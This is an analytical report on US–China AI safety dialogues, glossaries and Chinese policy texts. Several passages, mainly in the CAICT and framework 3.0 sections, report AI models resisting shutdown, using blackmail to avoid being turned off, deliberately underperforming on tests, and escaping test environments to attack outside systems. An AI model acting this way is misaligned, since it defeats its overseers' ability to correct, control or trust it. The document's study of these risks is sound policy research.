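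A single precedent is a poor guide to timing, and the CAC itself commissioned the first committee, which may have given that committee more influence. The voluntary tests could still become compulsory. If regulators refused to register a model until it had passed tests for loss of control, as they began to do with content tests in 2023, Sheehan's account would have predicted something well beyond the rules he based it on.

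## What has the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published?

Sheehan reconstructed private decisions in Beijing from documents and interviews. The Americans in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met Chinese security specialists in person for years and can ask them what they think. But the two sides have published only a small part of what they discuss, and the published material is mostly about AI in war, with very little about people losing control of AI.

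### Fourteen rounds since 2019

Chris Meserole, who then worked on AI at Brookings, helped start the dialogue. He explained why at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He and his colleagues feared that each country would build up its military AI in response to the other, and that a misunderstanding could then lead to a conflict neither wanted. They began with just two countries because useful norms on nuclear weapons had also emerged between two powers before spreading.

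Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gave a Chinese account of how the dialogue began. Her centre held a session on AI governance at a forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached a former vice foreign minister about a dialogue, and the first round took place that October. The automated transcript garbles the minister's name, but the description fits Fu Ying, whom Gregory Allen had heard call for cooperation on AI a year earlier.

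Other parts of the transcript also need careful reading. In a passage about agreeing on definitions, it quotes Xiao as asking "Why not challenge the U.S.", but she almost certainly said "China and the U.S."

The teams have met about twice a year, either in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, led the American side for several of those years. Xiao said she could draw on more than 20 Chinese experts, though not all of them came to every meeting. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue.

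Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the teams' most useful work. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand the dangers of unreliable AI, they may expect China to deploy it anyway, and may then cut corners themselves to keep up. Chinese officers could reason the same way. Each side has less reason to rush if the other's memo shows that it knows about the failures.

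The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote them so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side.

### What each side signed

The public record begins several years after the first meeting, because the participants had agreed to keep the early talks private. The main publications are listed below.

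- April 2024: Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* summarised the talks from the American side. It suggested subjects for official talks, including accidental military escalation, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes.
- August 2024: Each side published its own glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).
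- March 2025: Each side defined nine more terms, all related to risk. The teams had proposed 20 in Munich that February, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).
- After July 2025: Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offered a method for deciding which military AI crises to prevent first. Kahl and two Chinese participants, Sun Chenghao and Xiao, replied under their own names in the same publication.
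- January 2026: Each side added one term, "loss of control". The Chinese entry is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).
- June 2026: Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published five essays, each by a single Chinese author.
- July 2026: In the podcast Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, defended unofficial talks. Hass called the official US–China AI talks of 2024 "shambolic".

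None of these is a statement signed by both delegations. The glossaries are parallel texts, and Sisson's paper and the replies to it are separate essays on one web page. The glossaries and essays are good evidence of what the named Chinese authors were willing to say in public. The April 2024 summary is weaker evidence of Chinese views, because it reports them through American participants.

According to that summary, both teams agreed that AI weapons need human oversight and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle in November 2024. Sun's writing supports the American account but shows how narrow the agreement is. In his reply to Sisson, he wrote that nuclear command systems must keep people involved in or supervising decisions. In his 2026 essay, he called a complete ban on AI in those systems "unrealistic" and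 said both countries should consider AI's benefits. The agreement therefore covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that may advise the person making it.

### Two glossaries

The teams chose not to look for shared definitions, although Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, told the January 2025 event that they had produced a "common glossary". The Americans drew mainly on US government publications, and the Chinese on military reference works, national standards and an official paper submitted to the United Nations. Neither side's definitions bind its government.

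| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned system | A machine with no operator aboard that can use its power to perform missions | Almost the same wording |
| Autonomous weapons | Once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override them | Divides them into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" systems; the latter have at least five features, including no human control during the mission and no way to stop them |
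| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, tested weapons and trained operators | "Not an official military term"; people confirm key steps, such as the target and the strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because it deceives people, improves itself or copies itself | A system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

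The closest match, between the definitions of an unmanned system, is also the least informative. The American definition comes from a 2004 publication by a US standards agency. The Chinese glossary gives no source, but its wording is so similar that it probably comes from the same text. If so, the match shows that Chinese specialists read American documents, which Ding and Kania had already found, and not that the two militaries reached the same view separately.

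Because their definitions of autonomous weapons differ, Chinese and American officials could both promise to control "unacceptable" ones and still have different machines in mind. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it would not meet the Chinese description of an unacceptable one. Allen had made much the same complaint about China's position in 2018, and the glossary shows that the position had changed little. The American definition does not ban autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

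"Meaningful human control" has little official standing in either country. The American glossary took its definition from two scholars, and according to the Chinese glossary, the idea comes from academic papers. The definitions also differ. An officer who approves a strike after looking at a screen for two seconds might satisfy the Chinese definition, since a person has confirmed the target. The American definition would also require the officer to have enough information to judge the strike. Sun recognised this problem in his reply to Sisson, warning that human control is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

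Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the project to work on the glossary, said at the 2025 event that the glossary's purpose was to find out why the two sides define terms differently. For that purpose, it is more useful than a joint statement would have been, because it shows outsiders where the same English words have different meanings in Chinese documents and usually gives the source of each definition.

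### The last of 36 terms

Loss of control was the last of the 36 terms the two sides defined, and its definition appeared more than six years after their first meeting. According to the Chinese entry, Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Chinese regulators had raised the concern in their voluntary 2024 framework, before the term had an agreed meaning.

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese entry. He took part of it from a newer version of the framework, which describes AI that becomes self-aware, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. His definition is much broader and covers any system that fails to pursue its intended goals, even if the cause is a fairly ordinary malfunction. He also included cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which English-speaking specialists usually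 call misuse.

American participants also blur the distinction between AI that acts against human wishes and people who misuse AI. Kahl's reply to Sisson has one paragraph on "loss of control" scenarios, and the first danger he mentions is terrorists who use AI to develop weapons. When either side says it worries about loss of control, a reader has to check which of the two it means.

The Chinese entry is bilingual, and the two versions differ on one important point. In the English version, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for loss-of-control risks. In the Chinese version, developers regularly test their models, but there is no word for "required", so the sentence may well be a recommendation. A Western official who read only the English could easily conclude that China was about to make such tests compulsory.

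The American glossary also has an unusual definition. It defines an existential risk as an event that would permanently harm 20% of the world's population, or immediately make half of the world's infrastructure or habitable land unusable. Most of humanity could survive such an event, whereas many AI researchers use the term for extinction or something close to it.

Most of the other publications discuss AI mainly in relation to war. Sisson mentions the survival of the human species, but her method concerns military equipment that fails or that a government uses dangerously. In the Chinese essays of 2026, Qi Haotian of Peking University often uses "loss of control" to mean a military confrontation that escalates. Even when the 2025 panel turned to artificial general intelligence, Schneider described the main worry as machines that decide when countries go to war. Someone who searched these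 texts for "loss of control" would therefore overestimate the participants' concern about rogue AI.

The focus on war is unsurprising in a dialogue about national security. The Chinese participants may also have had less reason to raise artificial general intelligence. Hass said that they had been more sceptical than the Americans about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese view of intelligence as something that grows through experience and is never complete, and partly to Chinese companies' interest in practical uses. The second explanation is easier to test, and it had become less convincing by 2026 because Chinese companies were competing to build the most capable general models.

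The agenda may be changing. In her June 2026 essay, Xiao listed loss of control among the subjects of recent unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, but did not say which ones. In their podcast a few weeks later, Hass and Edelman named cyberattacks and biological weapons as shared concerns but did not mention loss of control.

### What the participants keep private

The memos on how AI fails would probably tell outsiders more about Chinese thinking than anything the two centres have published. Chinese specialists wrote them for American experts and did not expect the public to read them. The war games could be nearly as valuable. Each side sometimes chose the scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their choices revealed what each feared most, but she did not say what those differences were.

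Meserole said that privacy took pressure off the conversations and, along with dinners and informal talks, helped participants trust one another. Chinese participants could face serious trouble under China's secrecy laws if they admitted a weakness in the country's weapons and their words became public. But because the discussions were private, outsiders cannot tell whether the published agreements represent most of what was said or only the few points everyone could agree on.

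Secrecy also limits what participants can tell one another. IAPS points out that governments may want to hide the offensive and dual-use capabilities of their AI systems. It suggests that unofficial talks could still help share information about capabilities that developers did not intend. The published Brookings–Tsinghua texts do not describe such capabilities in any particular American or Chinese system.

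### One statement with many signatures

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which IAPS credits to a group called the Safe AI Forum, aim instead to produce a single short statement for the participants, mostly scientists, to sign. Three of the five red lines from their March 2024 meeting in Beijing concern what an AI system might do against its developers' wishes: replicate or improve itself, seek power, or deceive. The scientists had reached the centre of the problem nearly two years before security specialists published the American definition of loss of control, which names deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

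A shared statement, such as the one on red lines that Fu Ying signed, is much better evidence that its Chinese signatories accept a claim than any American summary of a private meeting. But a short text can hide disagreement, because two people can sign a ban on "power seeking" with different behaviour in mind. The glossaries show a similar difference over the meaning of "autonomous weapons".

### Do ties to the state make the talks worthless?

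The Chinese participants are not independent of the Party-state. CISS says it does research for several ministries, including the foreign ministry. The 14 people who worked on the 2024 Chinese glossary included two professors at a military university and two retired senior colonels. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the Chinese participants repeat official positions in friendlier language. The glossary's entry on autonomous weapons is mostly a quotation from a Chinese government paper. In her June 2026 essay, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and makes no similar request of Beijing, although in her reply to Sisson she asked both countries to reconsider how they see each other.

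Edelman's defence of unofficial talks in the podcast helps explain why these ties can be useful. He said participants can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", and that serving officials do not have time for a hundred hours of discussion. Chinese scholars who had no contact with officials would be little use for this. The American side also has close links to government, since Kahl, Hass and Edelman are all former officials.

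People who advise ministries are good sources on what Chinese officials are prepared to discuss, but their ties make them a less reliable guide to what Chinese experts privately believe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that even if Chinese scientists' public warnings about AI risk were propaganda aimed at foreigners, their main effect has been on opinion inside China.

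Readers should also be careful not to mistake six appearances by Xiao, one well-connected scholar, for agreement among six Chinese experts. Xiao led the glossary group, replied to Sisson and wrote one of the 2026 essays. MIRI cites an article she wrote in 2025 as a promising sign from China. Concordia's newsletter included her in *China US launch AI dialogue*, a collection of expert views around the May 2026 summit, and warned that such views were not official policy. In September she published another essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

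Qi's essay is the best evidence that the participants do more than repeat official positions. He noted that China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but wrote that in practice neither country is willing to look weak and both want to use the technology to shift the military balance in their own favour. This is less flattering to Beijing than its official position, but CISS published it in English.

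## Do the Oxford studies add independent evidence?

The Oxford researchers rely mostly on published documents, so outsiders can check more of their evidence than they can for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. It is harder to tell how much of that evidence is new, because many of the researchers also write for Concordia or Carnegie, and they cite some of the same Chinese texts.

"Oxford" can mean any of three bodies in this debate.

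- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the university. Robert Trager, who studies international relations, leads it with Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning. Its China group wants to find areas for joint agreements and to help convene official and unofficial talks with Chinese participants, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance*.
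- The Oxford China Policy Lab describes itself as a hub for research on China at Oxford. It aims to reduce global risks from US–China competition, and in 2023 it received a grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023).
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a programme at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, where the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Jeffrey Ding* places the author of the 2018 report. It is now a separate American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

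The three still share staff. Trager is also GovAI's international governance lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. The Policy Lab's director, Kayla Blomquist, is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin group and was recently a GovAI fellow, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. She also spent four years as an American diplomat in China.

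### Forty-four documents, 430 passages

The most useful of the Oxford-linked studies, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compares American and Chinese texts. Only one of its eight authors gave Oxford University as an affiliation, and two gave GovAI.

In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones. They found the government texts through Concordia's 2023 survey and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, and added white papers and technical reports from AI companies. Most of the texts dated from 2023 or later. They left out local rules, court decisions, think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people. They made an exception for two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

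Researchers then went through each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or method of governance they discussed, using labels adapted from a scheme from CSET, the Georgetown centre. They labelled 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two authors separately judged how far the countries overlapped on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often the coders agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on who did the coding.

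| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
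| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong overlap are matters of ordinary product quality. Catastrophic risks come under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate. American documents often discussed biological and chemical weapons, but Chinese ones did so less. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it classed them as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test can show whether a chatbot prints forbidden text, but not whether the chatbot makes a weapon easier to build than a search engine does, which was the greater concern in the American documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but much more discussion of it in the United States.

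The comparison is also lopsided. Companies wrote 48% of the Chinese passages, while the executive branch of the federal government wrote 85% of the American ones. On robustness, for example, the paper compares a framework from a US standards agency with white papers from Alibaba and a Chinese testing centre. The paper argues, reasonably, that companies influence policy and show how the rules work in practice. But even if Alibaba and an American agency share a concern, we still don't know whether the Chinese government shares it.

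Many of the American passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which, as the authors acknowledge, had been rescinded by the time the paper appeared. They explain their findings in detail only where overlap was strong or moderate, since they were looking for subjects to discuss. For liability, they report only that the overlap is "weak", so readers can't tell how far the countries differ.

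### What could rivals safely work on together?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what two hostile countries could research together without harming themselves. They considered four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

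They then judged four kinds of research against these dangers. Two came out as less risky:

- Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming a known figure is unlikely to make anyone's AI better, although inspectors in a data centre might learn other things.
- Protocols are shared rules and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Countries can write them from what they already know.

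Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked riskier. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous models. To measure a model's full capabilities, evaluators need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models.

This result complicates the document comparison's first recommendation, that the two governments discuss evaluating models for capabilities relevant to national security. The two positions are compatible if governments agree on what to test for and keep their methods secret, but organisers who read only the comparison could miss the danger. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers.

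The paper sets out the reasoning of 22 authors, none of whom listed a Chinese institution, and contains little information on what Chinese officials think. Its most relevant statistic is that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. But most American papers still had no foreign co-author, and scientists can work together without any agreement between their governments.

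The authors included verification partly because participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had recommended it. Siddiqui and another author, Conor McGurk, work for the Safe AI Forum, the group behind those dialogues. Their assessment of the risks is still useful, but the paper's recommendation of verification is not independent of the dialogues' recommendation.

### One report, three partner organisations

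The Oxford Martin group, Concordia and Carnegie were partners in the March 2025 report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists it among its own research. The report's 16 authors include Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia, and Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie.

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Companies tend to invest too little in such goods because they pay the full cost but share the benefit with everyone. Blomquist and colleagues thought AI safety partly fits this description, but noted that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so countries may not want to share it.

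An appendix describes four documents as evidence that the idea was gaining support internationally. One is a Chinese report released at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024, which lists K. Jia and J. Zhao among its authors. They are probably Kai Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Jing Zhao of Tsinghua, who also co-wrote the 2025 report. Academics often cite their own work, and it is useful to have Chinese scholars among the authors, but the 2024 report does not show that the idea had spread beyond this group.

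### Who wrote what

The author lists overlap a good deal across six well-known works.

| Person | Concordia survey, 2024 | Carnegie study of CnAISDA | Document comparison | Technical cooperation paper | Public good report | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwan Yee Ng | Author | | | | Author | Writer |
| Brian Tse | Author | | | | Author | |
| Scott Singer | | Author | Commented on draft | Author | Author | Writer |
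| Saad Siddiqui | | | Author | Author | | |
| Robert Trager | | | | Author | Author | |
| Ben Bucknall | | | | Author | | Chapter lead |
| Stephen Clare | | | Author | | | Lead writer |
| Conor McGlynn | | | Author | | | Core writer |

Their jobs overlap too. Singer has listed posts at Carnegie, the Oxford Martin group and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Ng's Oxford AIGI profile describes her as a Concordia manager and a former research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began. GovAI's profile of Tse still uses Concordia's old name, so Tse's affiliation with GovAI may be largely historical. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who wrote the CnAISDA study with Singer, also commented on drafts of the document comparison.

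The overlap matters least for the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 30 writers, outside reviewers and an advisory panel that included a Chinese nominee. Ng and Singer could not have imposed their view of China on all these people. But the report is still not a fully separate check on Concordia or Carnegie.

### Following one claim to its source

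Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that China had "increasing awareness" of the danger that AI could help people make weapons or mount cyberattacks. Their example was the set of requirements for generative AI that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. Their bibliography leads to CSET's English translation, which leads to the Chinese document.

Concordia's 2024 survey covers the same document. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a different part of it, in which TC260 tells companies to be cautious with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. A reader could therefore find this evidence in a translation, a survey and two academic papers, even though it all comes from one committee on one occasion.

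That evidence has also weakened, because TC260 removed the mention of chemical and biological weapons from a later draft, as Siddiqui and colleagues noted. A report that repeats the original line without checking would present deleted text as current Chinese thinking. The deletion does not show that TC260 stopped caring about severe risks, because its voluntary framework of September 2024 included loss of control among its risks.

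Suppose a man sees a car run a red light and tells five neighbours. The police can collect a statement from each neighbour, but all five depend on what one man saw. If there is a 20% chance that he was mistaken, there is also a 20% chance that all five statements are false. If five people had each watched the car, and each had an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 1 in 3,000.

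Reports on China rarely fit either case exactly. When several Chinese speakers read the same standard, they can catch one another's translation errors, so their agreement is some evidence that they have read it correctly. But they cannot learn from that one document whether other officials agree with it.

Wasil and Durgin used existing translations where they could find them. They quote the 2021 warning by Gao Wen and his co-authors in the same English words as Sheehan's 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, so both probably use the same translation. But Wasil and Durgin's version leaves out the condition about countermeasures, which makes the scientists sound more fatalistic.

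### How much overlap is too much?

Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field. If funders and editors banned everyone with a second affiliation, the reports would probably be worse because the writers would know less. Shared authors also sometimes disagree, and Blomquist and colleagues stated that no author necessarily endorsed every point.

Some of the work is also more independent than the author lists suggest. Siddiqui and colleagues took part of their sample from Concordia, but they read the documents in the original languages and reported differences that weaken the case for cooperation. Their reading is new evidence, though their sample adds less because a survey of AI safety tends to lead to documents that mention safety. They did not report how many texts came from Concordia's list.

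Wasil and Durgin were further from this circle and ran their own searches in Chinese, starting with the term for general AI and adding words such as "existential risk". They found a 2020 warning by Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could fight humans. But they looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the wider debate. They described those worried about existential risk as an influential minority, but their search shows only that such people exist in China, not how many Chinese experts disagree with them.

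Hawkish analysts may also form a closed circle. Alex Colville wrote both ASPI's newsletter and the China Media Project's criticism of Carnegie, so an objection that appears in both comes from one critic. CNAS published both Allen's 2019 report and *Red Lines*. Readers should check the sources of these warnings in the same way before treating them as independent.

Colville concedes only that some of the risks in China's testing standards match international concerns. Even so, this supports the Oxford findings more than another paper by Siddiqui or Singer would, because Colville usually disagrees with them.

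## Do Chinese texts for domestic readers match those for foreign readers?

Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations from their comparison because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people. Some critics openly distrust China's messages to foreigners. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they argue that Beijing has long been deceptive on subjects such as arms control and will use talks on AI as "a performative cover" for its objections to export controls.

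If the critics are right, Chinese officials and experts should sound more worried about severe AI risks when they address foreigners than when they address one another. Analysts can test this by comparing two texts on the same issue from the same period, one for each audience. The best pairs also share an author or institution, because texts by different writers may differ for reasons unrelated to the audience.

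### Who is a text for?

Language is the most obvious clue to a text's intended readers. A *China Daily* editorial in English is for foreigners, while a Chinese-language article in *Study Times*, a newspaper under the Central Party School, is for the officials the school trains. The venue is another clue, since a speech at Davos has mostly foreign listeners, while one at WAIC in Shanghai has many Chinese and foreign listeners. A document that appears days before a summit may be meant to influence it, unless its publisher releases one at the same time every year.

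An order for officials to study a text is the strongest sign that it matters within China, because their superiors then expect them to act on it, or at least repeat it. An article in *Study Times* is weaker evidence, because publication there brings an idea to officials' attention but doesn't make it policy.

Some texts address both audiences. The standards committee TC260 wants Chinese companies to follow its AI Safety Governance Framework and foreign governments to notice it. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes the English version of the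 2026 edition as "clearly aimed for Western audiences". The framework therefore can't be treated as a purely domestic or purely foreign-facing text, though analysts can compare its Chinese and English wording.

### CAICT's ranking and two texts from the same month

On 24 November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released a 58-page report on AI safety. According to *AI Safety in China*, the report proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

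| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Unspecified risks already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
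| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited reach | Little present threat |

A chatbot that leaks customer data therefore ranks above an AI system that escapes human control. This is partly because the variables overlap. An immature technology is unlikely to cause a disaster soon, so the scheme largely counts the same reassuring fact twice. Multiplying severity by likelihood might give a different ranking, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people means as many deaths, on average, as the certain death of ten thousand. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

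CAICT's January 2026 report, a separate study for industry, gives a reason to doubt the likelihood estimates. It notes that companies struggle to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. The probability of losing control of a system that does not yet exist must be at least as hard to estimate.

The November report can be compared with one aimed at foreign readers, which an expert committee of the World Internet Conference published in Chinese and English that same month. The internet regulator, the CAC, organises the conference. The committee warned that advanced AI threatened international security "and even human survival", and proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. *AI Safety in China* noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned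 AI and did not discuss its safety.

These two texts had very different writers as well as different readers. Zeng Yi of Beijing's AI safety institute led the conference report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. CAICT, which produced the other text, answers to the industry ministry. The contrast between a warning about human survival for the world and a medium-to-low ranking for officials at home fits what the critics would predict. But Zeng was just as alarmed when he wrote for Party officials in *Study Times* ten months later, so his own views explain his tone better than his audience does.

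A second pair of texts is more awkward for Beijing. CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public. Three days later, the government published an arms control white paper in both languages that called risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". *AI Safety in China* suggested that the government may have singled out chemicals to advertise a workshop it had recently co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. Neither text is good evidence of how much effort China puts into preventing a chemical attack aided by AI.

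### Brakes for Davos, a flywheel for industry

Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI reported that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) that AI should "always remain under human control", according to CNA.

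The main domestic text to compare with these speeches is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society. CAICT's January report begins with this policy. The report describes innovation and adoption as a "flywheel" and argues that industry can develop well only if the flywheel has a "safety core". It also says that unsolved safety problems are seriously limiting the technology's benefits.

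Ding and CAICT both argue that safety lets development go faster, Ding with the image of brakes and CAICT with that of a flywheel. Foreigners who thought Ding supported slowing down missed the part of his comparison about going faster. Ding and CAICT differ in which dangers they put first. CAICT writes mainly about fake content, biased decisions and weak software, and discusses AI that surpasses people or becomes self-aware only in a closing passage on the distant future.

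CAICT's readers still learn a good deal about current warning signs. CAICT describes one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs to avoid being turned off. Both models are American, and Chinese companies could take these results either as a warning about their own systems or as a problem for their foreign competitors.

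Chinese readers also see calls for cooperation with the United States. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) describes a 1 June *People's Daily* commentary that opened by speaking warmly of joint work with Washington. Tsinghua CISS also published Xiao Qian's 2026 essay in Chinese, including its appeal for expert talks on frontier risks and its request that Washington change its mindset.

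Foreign readers may get a more selective account of what Chinese experts and companies think. An English-language essay from Tsinghua CISS said that a consensus on AI risk was emerging in China, and cited Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, for his emphasis on safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Colville reports that Tang has also named superintelligence and self-improving AI as Z.ai's goals. Tang may well support both safety testing and the pursuit of superintelligence, but foreign officials would want to know about both.

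Other accounts of the domestic debate suggest that "consensus" is too strong a word. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese specialists were focused mainly on American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. The guest in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind".

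### Three versions of one framework

Readers can compare CNA's description of the first two versions of TC260's framework with the Chinese text of the latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | Released | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; adds preventing loss of control as a principle |
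| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, which might outrun human foresight and control |

Version 3.0 presents the danger as less distant than before. It includes a box on reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of a test environment and attacked outside systems to raise their scores. The last description fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company.

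Version 2.0 had already discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than its predecessor, according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* pointed to its new principles for grading risks. Foreign and domestic readers received similar explanations of these changes. *China Daily* reported a concern about human survival to its foreign readers by quoting Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, who had written on the CAC's website that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. CNA also cited an expert interpretation on that website, possibly Wang's, that mentioned AI "breaking loose".

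Version 3.0 contains evidence for both the critics and those who take Beijing's concern seriously. It lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety, a complaint the critics expect. But it also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. Chinese companies promote open models abroad, so a pure advertisement would have left this warning out. Version 3.0 asks for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, but it calls innovation and development the "first priority".

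On the English contents page, TC260 translates one Chinese term, *yansheng*, as "secondary" in the heading about a class of risks and as "derivative" in the heading about safeguards against them, so a reader without Chinese might look for two separate classes. TC260 also translates *anquan* as "safety" throughout the English headings, even where the Chinese text covers stolen model weights and cyberattacks.

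None of the three versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through the framework's yearly updates. The wider audience may also make the framework easier to publish. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, presented version 2.0 as guidance for the world on the English site of a state science newspaper.

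More practical documents have been narrower. *AI Safety in China* reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. Later that year the revised Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties, according to another issue of the newsletter. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, also from the newsletter, found that TC260's 90-page study of AI agents was mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Whether a document imposes duties on companies seems to predict its coverage of loss of control at least as well as its intended audience does.

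### September 2026

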